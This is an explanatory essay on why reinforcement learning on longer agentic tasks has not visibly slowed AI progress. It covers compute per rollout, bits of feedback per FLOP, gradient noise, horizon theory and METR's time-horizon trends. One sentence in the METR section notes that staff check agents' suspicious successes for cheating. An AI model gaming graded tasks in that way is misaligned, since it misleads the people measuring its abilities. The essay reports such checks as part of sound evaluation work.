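# Why training on longer tasks has not visibly slowed AI progress

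## The argument that longer tasks should slow AI progress

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it towards the behaviour that scored well. The leading language model companies began to rely on RL with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, first for mathematics and short coding problems, then increasingly for work that would take a skilled person hours or days. Long tasks are awkward to train on because the model has to finish one before anyone can tell how well it did. Many people who follow the field therefore expected training to become more expensive and AI progress to slow. Progress has instead stayed fast, and by some measures it has sped up. People who have noticed this disagree about why.

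### How a model learns from an attempt

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at building software features. In one practice task, the model gets the code for an online shop and has to add a way for customers to save a basket and come back to it later. It works as an agent, which means it can act as well as write. It opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again.

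Everything the model reads and writes during a task is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, a computer has to pass numbers through the whole model. This work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. In a simple network, each parameter (a number set during training) requires about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore requires about 200 billion FLOP per token, and an attempt with ten times as many tokens requires roughly ten times as many FLOP.

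Before the model starts on the shop's code, it has gone through pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token of a huge body of text, much of it program code. Feedback in pretraining is immediate because the text contains the right answer. Each prediction is compared with the real next token, and the model learns something from every token.

RL has no such answer sheet. Nobody has written down the correct next keystroke for the basket feature, and many different programs would work. So the model makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, and a grader scores it. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the feature behaves as it should. The score is the reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that build such tasks, describe the same arrangement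 for office work. The agent might have to build a pivot table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares it with a reference solution.

The plainest method for turning rewards into learning is the policy gradient, which makes every token of a good rollout more likely and every token of a bad one less likely. "Good" here usually means better than the model's other attempts at the same task. Say the model tries the basket feature 64 times and 16 attempts pass. Its pass rate is 25%, so a passing rollout lies 0.75 above the average reward and a failing one 0.25 below it. In its simplest form the rule is:

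adjustment from a rollout = (its reward − the average reward) × (the change to the parameters that would make its tokens more likely)

The first bracket has no value until the grade arrives. The agent may have produced half a million tokens of careful work on the basket, but without the grade, nothing determines whether training should make those tokens more or less likely. The grade then applies equally to all of them, so after a pass, training reinforces the twenty minutes the agent wasted in the wrong file as strongly as the line that fixed the bug.

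The FLOP spent on a task produce no learning if all 64 attempts fail or all 64 pass, because every rollout then scores exactly the average and the bracket is zero. For this reason, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One interviewee would drop a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time.

A larger task might be to rebuild the shop's entire checkout, which would take a skilled engineer days. The rollout would have many more tokens but still end in a single grade.

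### Where the question came from

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) raised the problem in April of that year in *Questions about the Future of AI*. In the older practice of training models on people's ratings, one sample is one short reply. With RL for agents, an agent might have to do two hours' worth of computer work before anyone could see whether it had done the job right. Patel asked whether this would slow AI progress. He also asked why labs were spending so little on RL, citing a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that they spent only around $1 million on it, at a time when the underlying models cost hundreds of millions.

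In April 2026, Patel wrote in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that progress seemed to have been fast, perhaps even faster than before. He asked what the earlier intuition of a slowdown had missed, and listed this first among four questions for a prize essay. He set out that intuition in two parts.

One part of the argument is that longer tasks reduce the reward signal per FLOP. As tasks lengthen, the model must do days of work for each grade, so a given amount of compute yields fewer grades. Patel said this holds "if we're still in a naive policy gradient world", a condition people tend to drop when they repeat the point. RL could provide far less signal per FLOP than pretraining, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the difference at a factor of between a thousand and a million.

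The other part of the argument concerns the supply of compute. Between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and its reasoning models o1 and o3, RL compute rose by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Patel thought it infeasible to repeat such a jump straight away. The philosopher Toby Ord had explained why in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025. RL began as a tiny addition to pretraining, so in Ord's illustration the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 only raised total training compute from 1.01 times the pretraining amount to 1.1 times. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 times the pretraining amount to 11 times, which is 5.5 times as much compute. By Ord's estimate, labs had already scaled RL up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and a second millionfold increase would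 multiply that cost by a million.

Either worry could be right without the other. Cheap compute would run out even if every practice task took ten minutes. But each worry makes the other worse, because on this account each grade needs more FLOP just as additional FLOP stop being cheap.

Patel said he picked the contest's four questions because language models answered them unsatisfyingly, listing five plausible explanations without identifying the crucial one. The contest drew over 600 essays. Patel gave first place to a plan for spending the OpenAI Foundation's money, second to an essay on economic policy for countries outside the AI supply chain, and third to one on how AI labs might turn a profit. The runner-up, Ege Erdil, co-founded a company that builds RL tasks, but none of the three winners chose the question about RL, so the contest left Patel without a published answer to it.

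### The same idea in a 2020 forecast

The reasoning is older than the models it is now about. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. For the hypotheses she relied on most, she multiplied three terms:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

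F is the number of FLOP the model needs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A person reads about three or four words in a second, according to an example Epoch AI quotes from Cotra's report. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and earlier machine-learning results, so that KP^α gives the number of data points a model of that size must learn from. H is the "effective horizon length", which is how much data, in subjective seconds, the model must process on average before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to it was an improvement.

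In next-token prediction, the horizon H is very short because each prediction can be checked immediately. The basket feature is graded only once, at the end, so the naive value of H is the length of the whole rollout. Because H multiplies all the other factors in the compute estimate, a horizon ten times as long requires ten times the compute.

In Cotra's worked example, lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour raises the cost of training from about $56,000 to about $200 million, at the prices she used. The example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can, with about 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With a horizon of one subjective hour (3,600 seconds), training it takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For transformative AI, her median estimates were about 10^31 FLOP if horizons of around half a minute sufficed, 3 × 10^34 for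 horizons of about nine hours, and 10^38 for horizons of about a year. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explained to lay readers that a million tries at an hour-long task cost more than a million tries at a one-second task. He added, however, that a model that has had a million tries at writing a good next sentence may be able to write a long essay one sentence at a time, with no training on whole essays.

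Because of that complication, Cotra's formula uses an "effective" horizon, which need not equal the length of the task. A Dota 2 match lasts about twenty minutes, yet OpenAI's bot played the video game strongly after training with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra also considered a toy problem in which a simulated body must learn how to move and which way to go. Learning to move is hard but gives quick feedback, while choosing a direction is simple but gives feedback only after 10,000 steps. If the model needs a million one-step lessons and a hundred 10,000-step lessons, the average lesson is about two steps long.

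How far this goes is extremely sensitive to how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. In one version of her model, some fraction of the training data goes to skills on the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if that fraction is 0.2, but only fifteen minutes if it is 0.8.

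Cotra listed several ways researchers might deliberately shorten the horizon. They could reward behaviour that tends to lead to good outcomes later, have the model imitate experts, or train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. She thought it more plausible that these tactics would reduce horizons to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her list already includes several of the explanations people now offer for the missing slowdown.

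### From costlier attempts to slower progress

Sean Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, a reply to Patel's question, gives the argument in its usual short form: harder tasks need more FLOP to complete, so they need more FLOP to train on, so training takes longer. This combines the claims that each rollout takes more compute, that each training run takes more compute, and that progress slows. One can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

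Rollouts on longer tasks generally cost more because they use more tokens. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that 64 attempts at a single task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, cost $480. At five million tokens per attempt, they would cost $4,800. This increase can be avoided only if the same work comes to require fewer tokens or each token becomes cheaper.

The cost of a training run depends on something else as well, namely how many rollouts the model needs. Leaving aside the computation for the updates themselves, it comes to:

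cost of a run = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × cost per token

Suppose rebuilding the checkout takes fifty times as many tokens as adding the basket. If the model needs as many checkout-sized tasks as it once needed basket-sized ones, the training run will use fifty times as many tokens. But the model may have already learned most of the relevant skill from shorter tasks, and may need only a fiftieth as many long ones to learn the rest. In that case, training on long tasks would use no more tokens than training on short ones did, even though each long rollout would still use fifty times as many.

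Progress is the capability that developers add per year. Training runs that need more compute slow it only if that need grows faster than the compute available and the efficiency with which developers use it combined. Both have grown quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the growth of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) at 10.7 times a year, where Cotra had expected 3.6. At that pace, effective compute grows fiftyfold in about twenty months, enough to offset a fiftyfold rise in the compute a run needs. The figure describes AI training in general, though, and RL on long tasks may not have become more efficient as quickly.

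Long rollouts take time as well as money and chips. A lab with unlimited chips could run more rollouts in parallel, but it would still have to wait for each one to finish. Cotra expected that training with very long horizons would require models to run at thousands of steps per second, because training at human speed would take too long.

For the argument to hold, progress must also depend on RL on long tasks. If developers can improve their models as much by other means, expensive rollouts will change how they train but not how fast they progress. A slowdown may also be hard to recognize. Redwood Research argues that the steady trends in AI are the sum of many hard-won advances, without which progress would have slowed. On that view, longer tasks could slow progress without visibly changing the trend, because the usual flow of new ideas has made up for it.

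The explanations on offer each deny some step between the expensive rollout and the slowdown:

- Developers may have spent far more compute on RL, which had room to grow because it started from so little.
- Attempts may have become cheaper and faster, in line with Epoch AI's observation that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.
- Each attempt may teach the model more than a single pass or fail can, for instance through partial credit or grades for intermediate steps.
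- Skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones, so that the model needs few long rollouts.
- Models may be stronger before RL begins, and so succeed often enough to learn from tasks that would have defeated their predecessors; Patel remarked in 2025 that smarter models have a better idea of what to do when stuck.
- The slowdown may be real but lie where current measures do not look, such as in work with slow or unclear feedback. Goedecke doubts that people can still judge the rate of improvement, now that models are close to human level on so many topics.

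## How the cost of a training signal grows with task length

Longer tasks use more FLOP per grade, and they also tend to make the training signal noisier and slower to arrive. The more steeply these effects grow with task length, the more the proposed explanations have to account for.

### The compute in one rollout

Learning from a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it. Training starts with a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter, the same as generation. It also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open model for writing code, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass because it calculates derivatives for both the parameters and the inputs. Together, the two passes take about 6 FLOP per parameter, the figure that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language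 Models* (2020) made standard for pretraining.

For a model with N active parameters (those it uses for each token), generating a rollout of T tokens takes about 2NT FLOP and training on it takes about 6NT, for a total of about 8NT.

Attention adds to this. It is the mechanism by which the model looks back at earlier tokens, and the longer the rollout has gone on, the more there is to look back at. For a model with L layers, each d numbers wide, the total becomes:

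compute per rollout ≈ 8NT + 8LdT²

The parameter term grows in proportion to length, and the attention term grows with its square. In a standard network, attention overtakes the parameters once the context length in tokens is about twelve times the network's width. A model with 100 layers of width 9,000 has roughly 100 billion parameters and reaches this crossover at about 108,000 tokens. Adding the saved basket to the online shop, at 500,000 tokens, would take 4 × 10^17 FLOP for the parameters and 1.8 × 10^18 for attention. A rollout of five million tokens in one context would take more than eighty times as much compute, rather than ten. An agent can avoid this by summarizing or discarding old material so that its context never exceeds a fixed number of tokens. Compute per token then stops rising, and total compute grows in proportion to length, which is the mildest case.

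Rollouts have already become much longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts them at about 500 tokens for a grade-school maths problem, 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem, and 100,000 to 500,000 or more for an agent that uses tools over dozens of turns.

Counting FLOP also understates how much chip time generation takes. Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP, but *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) estimates that it took about 80% of the chip time in a run that trained a small model to work in a command-line terminal. During generation, the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, so the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. In training, the whole rollout already exists, so the chips can process its tokens together. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a FLOP of generation occupies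 a chip about twelve times as long as a FLOP of training.

### Bits per FLOP

Patel has split the efficiency of training into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A sample in pretraining is one token and takes about 6N FLOP, while a sample in RL is a whole rollout and takes at least 8NT FLOP. For the basket rollout, RL therefore gives about 670,000 times fewer samples per FLOP than pretraining.

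The second factor depends on how surprising the feedback is. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, then seeing that token conveys −log p bits, with logarithms to base 2. A token the model thought had one chance in eight conveys three bits. A pass-or-fail grade can teach, on average, at most

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

bits, where p is now the pass rate. This peaks at one bit when p is 50%. At the basket task's pass rate of 25% it is 0.81 bits. At 2%, around the lowest pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, it is 0.14, and at 0.1% it is 0.01. The ceiling falls in the same way towards 100%, because a pass that everyone expected teaches little.

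Patel argued that RL can compete with pretraining per sample only in a narrow band of pass rates that a model reaches late in training. He plotted the pass rate on a logarithmic scale because he assumed that each tenfold improvement takes about the same compute. On that scale, grades provide almost no training signal across nearly the whole range. The assumption is doubtful because scaling laws describe errors in predicting tokens, not pass rates.

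His comparison also unfairly favours RL. It compares the information from seeing a correct answer that had probability p with an average over passes and failures, which makes RL appear to do better when p is above 50%. That cannot be right, because anyone who sees the correct answer can work out whether a guess was right. Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Learning the correct answer gives 1.49 bits on average, while learning whether one sampled guess was correct gives 0.91.

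Longer tasks can reduce both the number of samples per FLOP and the information in each sample. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. The longer task gives a tenth as many samples per FLOP, and the most information each sample can carry drops from 0.97 bits to 0.06, so the maximum bits per FLOP falls about 170-fold. Real agents notice and repair mistakes, and labs can choose long tasks that their models sometimes pass. In that case, only the tenfold loss in samples per FLOP remains.

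The worry about slowing progress is justified only if this loss keeps growing. If RL always required 10,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining, each doubling of compute would still double the number of bits. But if rollouts get longer in proportion to how many the lab has already run, total compute grows with the square of the number of rollouts, so 100 times the compute produces only ten times as many rollouts.

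### Ord's figures

In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimated the gap at between a thousand and a million. Some of his figures are much firmer than others.

| Stage of training | Most a model could learn | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | 16 bits per token | Arithmetic: one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Once the model knows how common each token is | About 11 bits per token | Average surprise of a token, ignoring context |
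| Most of pretraining | About 3 bits per token | Ord's estimate, with a rough check against GPT-4 |
| RL in the period of o1 | Under 1 bit per 10,000 tokens | Inference from DeepSeek's published models |
| RL on tasks of about 1.5 human hours | Under 1 bit per million tokens | Guess based on a token allowance for o3 |

Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4's storage capacity. He assumed that the model had about 10^12 parameters, which could hold about 3 × 10^13 bits, and that it trained on about 10^13 tokens. This gives about 3 bits of storage per token. The agreement shows that the model had enough capacity to store that much information, but not that it used all of that capacity.

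The leading American labs do not publish the length of their rollouts, so for the o1 period Ord looked at DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models. Its R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a math competition for American high-school students, and an updated version used about 23,000. The figure of 10,000 tokens is a reasonable minimum for DeepSeek's models, but applying it to OpenAI's is a guess.

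The last row has the weakest support, and the factor of a million depends on it. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete, had allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that a million of the tokens were output, but acknowledged that he did not know how many o3 typically used. At 3 bits per token for pretraining, his guess implies a gap of about three million, which he rounds to the order of a million. If o3 actually produced 100,000 output tokens, the gap would be 300,000, and it would remain very large under any plausible correction.

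### Noise

A grade at the end of a long rollout is also harder to interpret, because the policy gradient applies it equally to every token. Suppose only one of a thousand decisions determined whether the basket feature worked. The other 999 still contribute to the parameter update in directions unrelated to success, and these contributions cancel out only when the lab averages over many rollouts.

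Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the build-up of noise to a random walk in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. The sum of n random pushes has a typical size of √n, and its variance, the usual measure of noise, is proportional to n. A single decisive push stays the same size as n grows. With ten times as many decisions, the lab therefore needs about ten times as many rollouts to detect the decisive one equally clearly. Li and colleagues also observed training runs that improved for hundreds of updates and then collapsed after the updates suddenly became much larger, which they trace to this kind of noise.

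Wei and colleagues give the relation a precise form. They define the noise scale as the variance of the estimate from one rollout divided by the squared length of the average estimate. It is roughly the number of rollouts at which signal and noise are equal. They prove that

noise scale ≤ C × H / m² − 1

where H is the number of actions in a rollout, C limits how strongly any one action can push the parameters, and m is the least length of the true gradient. The total reward must lie between 0 and 1, and neither C nor m may depend on H.

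This is an upper limit, so the noise could grow more slowly. Wei and colleagues tested this by training small networks on two simulated control problems, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged body run, with rollouts of 5 to 200 actions. Over this fortyfold increase in length, the noise scale rose 41-fold for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for the runner (from 144 to 4,032), close to the linear growth in the formula. They did not measure the noise scale in language models. Their two language-model settings, mathematics and terminal work, differ in so many ways besides length that the results cannot isolate the effect of length.

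If the same held for language models, the argument would be much stronger. With tasks ten times as long, an equally reliable update would need ten times as many rollouts, each costing ten times as much, so the update would cost a hundred times as much. Length here means the number of actions the agent takes. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) points out in a similar derivation that failed and unproductive actions can make a rollout much longer than the task requires. An agent that wastes fewer actions therefore gets a less noisy signal from the same task, at lower cost.

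### Calendar time

At 100 tokens per second, a rollout of 500,000 tokens takes nearly an hour and a half, not counting the time to run programs and tests. DeepSeek made 10,400 successive updates to train R1-Zero, a version of its model that learned to reason from RL without worked examples, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. If each update had to wait for a rollout that long, training would take about twenty months. Extra chips would not shorten this, because each update builds on the one before.

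In the simplest arrangement, each update also waits for the slowest rollout in its batch. *Heddle* (2026), which presents a system for scheduling rollouts, reports that the slowest agent took more than four times as long as the median one. Most of the chips do little work during the wait. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that chips can be idle or underused for 60% or more of the rollout phase when contexts are long, and the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as growing with reasoning length.

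A lab can avoid this wait by letting rollouts continue while it updates the model. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that one such arrangement roughly doubled the speed of training. But the model has changed by the time a long rollout ends, so the grade applies to an older version's behaviour. Wei and colleagues accepted rollouts up to four versions old in their terminal experiments. If updates came every ten minutes, the basket rollout would span eight of them.

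### How much a few bits can teach

So far the argument has used bits to measure how much a model learns, which Ord himself warns against. The formulas give only the most a model could learn from its feedback. Bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment counts for many bits in pretraining but is almost useless, whereas it is nearly always useful to know whether a program works.

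R1-Zero shows that a model can improve greatly in training even when its grades contain little information. Thinking Machines, an AI company, calculates that DeepSeek graded 5.3 million attempts during R1-Zero's training. At one bit each, the grades contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over the same training. On Ord's rough figures for GPT-4, pretraining supplies nearly six million times as many bits as these grades, but it is implausible that it contributed six million times as much to solving competition problems. Beren Millidge opens *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) with the same puzzle.

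The change to the model can contain even less information than the grades could supply. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a model of 7.6 billion parameters and used RL on mathematics problems to train only 13 added numbers, which take up 208 bits. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training only the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that gain.

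Morris and colleagues suggest that RL can work with so little because its signal is sparse but clean. A worked solution contains its author's phrasing and layout along with the mathematics, and training a model to imitate it doesn't separate the parts that matter from the rest. A grade correlates only with what affects success. On a set of grade-school word problems, training 13 parameters with RL gave 91% accuracy, while training 13 to imitate solutions gave 83%.

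These are short mathematics problems, though, and the model came from the Qwen family, whose pretraining may have included similar ones. RL most likely selected an ability the model already had, which takes few bits of information. Grades might improve the model much less on a kind of work it had never seen.

Even a valuable bit takes more compute to obtain when it arrives at the end of a longer rollout. If the model learned a fixed amount from each grade, however large, the amount learned per FLOP would fall tenfold when rollouts became ten times as long. To avoid that drop, the model has to learn more from a long rollout than from a short one.

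### Do longer tasks need more attempts?

Theorists have asked a related question: how many attempts does a learner need as tasks get longer? In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number must grow in proportion to the horizon, the number of steps in an attempt. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*

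Wang and colleagues consider an agent that moves among S states and can take one of A actions in each. Rewards are never negative, and they add up to at most 1 per attempt, however long the attempt is. They prove that an algorithm can, with high probability, find a strategy within ε of the best one after a number of attempts that is polynomial in S, A, 1/ε and the logarithm of the horizon H. The bound depends on length mainly through the cube of log H. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles the logarithm and so multiplies the bound by about eight. Under the conjecture, the number of attempts would have had to grow a hundredfold.

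The proof works because the algorithm reuses data from earlier attempts. Each attempt shows what happens when the agent takes certain actions in certain states, and longer attempts provide more of these observations. The algorithm can combine them to simulate attempts with strategies it has never tried. A plain policy gradient does not use the observations this way and relies on the final reward.

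Later work removed the logarithm. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the number of attempts need not depend on the horizon at all when the numbers of states and actions are fixed, though their bound grows exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) replaced this with polynomial growth. In July 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, bounded the total reward an agent loses over K attempts, compared with the best strategy. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

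√(SAK) + S⁸A³

with no H in it. Once K is large, the first term dominates, and it matches the best possible result for problems that last a single step. In this setting, then, a long task need not take more attempts to learn than a one-step choice.

The setting is very different from a language model writing software. Zhang describes the state of a model that is reasoning as the prompt and everything it has written since. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^50 continuations of ten tokens, so the model will hardly ever be in the same state twice. The bound of Wang and colleagues grows with about the fifth power of the number of states, which makes it too large to be useful here. They note that practical problems can have huge numbers of states, and that most results for such problems still depend polynomially on the horizon. Their algorithm is also impractical, because the number of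 strategies it has to simulate grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhou and colleagues' result requires actions to have the same effects at every step. They note that some dependence on the horizon is in general unavoidable when the effects can change from step to step.

All these theorems count attempts, not the steps within them, so the compute needed for each attempt still grows with its length. They are therefore consistent with estimates like Cotra's, in which the horizon multiplies the compute per data point and not the number of data points. But they show that longer tasks don't necessarily need more attempts as well, as the noise in the policy gradient would suggest they do.

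### What has to make up the difference

The effect of length on a training run comes down to three quantities:

learning per run = (RL compute ÷ compute per rollout) × useful learning per rollout

The bracket is the number of rollouts the lab can run. The last term is the average improvement per rollout on the tasks the lab cares about, and it replaces Patel's bits. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show whether training has slowed, but it does show what would be enough to prevent a slowdown. If rollouts become ten times as expensive, the lab keeps its pace with three times the compute, half the cost per token and two thirds more improvement per rollout, because 3 × 2 × 1.67 is about 10.

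| Explanation | What it changes in the equation |
|---|---|
| More compute for RL | Raises RL compute |
| Cheaper and faster attempts | Lowers compute per rollout; faster attempts also shorten the calendar time, which the equation omits |
| More feedback from each attempt | Raises useful learning per rollout, for instance through grades for intermediate steps or a second model that estimates the chance of success midway |
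| Skills that carry over from short tasks | Lowers average compute per rollout, because cheap short rollouts teach part of what long tasks require |
| Stronger models before RL | Raises useful learning per rollout by lifting pass rates away from zero; may lower compute per rollout if the model wastes fewer steps |

If there is a hidden slowdown, these changes have not made up the difference on some kinds of work, and the usual measures do not cover that work. Ord expects something like this, with models continuing to improve at what labs train them on but improving less elsewhere.

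## How fast AI has progressed while its tasks grew longer

The best public evidence on whether progress has slowed comes from METR, which began publishing models' time horizons in early 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than they did before. If longer tasks were increasingly holding back progress, each doubling would have taken longer.

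### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so two hours and eight hours average to four hours rather than five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

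AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. A program grades the results, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The logarithm on the left is the natural one. A stronger model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

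Suppose that α is 4, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes. The model should then succeed on 88% of attempts at 16-minute tasks, 73% at 64 minutes, 50% at 256 minutes and 27% at 1,024 minutes, which is about 17 hours. Its time horizon is 256 minutes, and it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 37 minutes. If a new version raised α to 4.5 and left β unchanged, both the time horizon and the task length for 80% success would double.

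In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph does not address reliability. That is a good reason not to leave a model unsupervised on a task as long as its time horizon. The objection matters less for the rate of progress, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates.

An agent with a two-hour time horizon may reliably succeed at some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others. METR's GPT-5 agent had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster.

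The horizon also describes the tasks a model can do, which may differ from the ones it trained on. Zhang's token counts leave little doubt that rollouts have become much longer. But labs do not publish the length of their training tasks, so outsiders cannot compare it with a particular model's horizon.

### The doubling times

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the same data, the doubling time from 2024 on was shorter, at about four months.

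In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR compared the doubling times under both sets, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using the old estimates for models before 2023 |
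| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent models on either set of tasks. But the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 also fell by a fifth, mostly because of the new tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper.

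The new tasks did not stay hard for long. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it replaced the tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also includes more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment.

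A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024 and almost the same as the 109 days on the original tasks. Because the tasks changed in between, these figures cannot show whether the pace rose or fell a little during 2026. A rougher check gives a similar pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so horizons had to double about every four months to reach 27 hours by November 2026.

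AI progress does not appear to have slowed, although people expected it to, including forecasters who thought the faster pace would fade once RL could no longer grow so quickly. METR says it does not fit a curve that levels off to its data because it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing.

### Other measures of the pace

METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a general index that combines many benchmarks (the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI), and WeirdML, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools.

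Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves' predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, compared its predictions with the models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

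Progress on three of the four measures sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent RL had not focused on such restricted conditions. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

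This shows that progress sped up around the time labs began to use RL heavily. It is weaker evidence about the effect of moving RL to longer tasks, because any resulting slowdown would appear among the reasoning models themselves. Only two of Epoch AI's eight curves could represent a slowdown, and only as a sudden break. The other six were straight or bent upwards. Still, a straight line for reasoning models predicted new ones well, which would be surprising if their progress had been fading quickly. Epoch AI also notes that models began to use much more compute to answer questions at about the time progress sped up, so training may not account for all of the speedup.

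Frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small and the two versions of the index may not match exactly, but the later pace is no slower.

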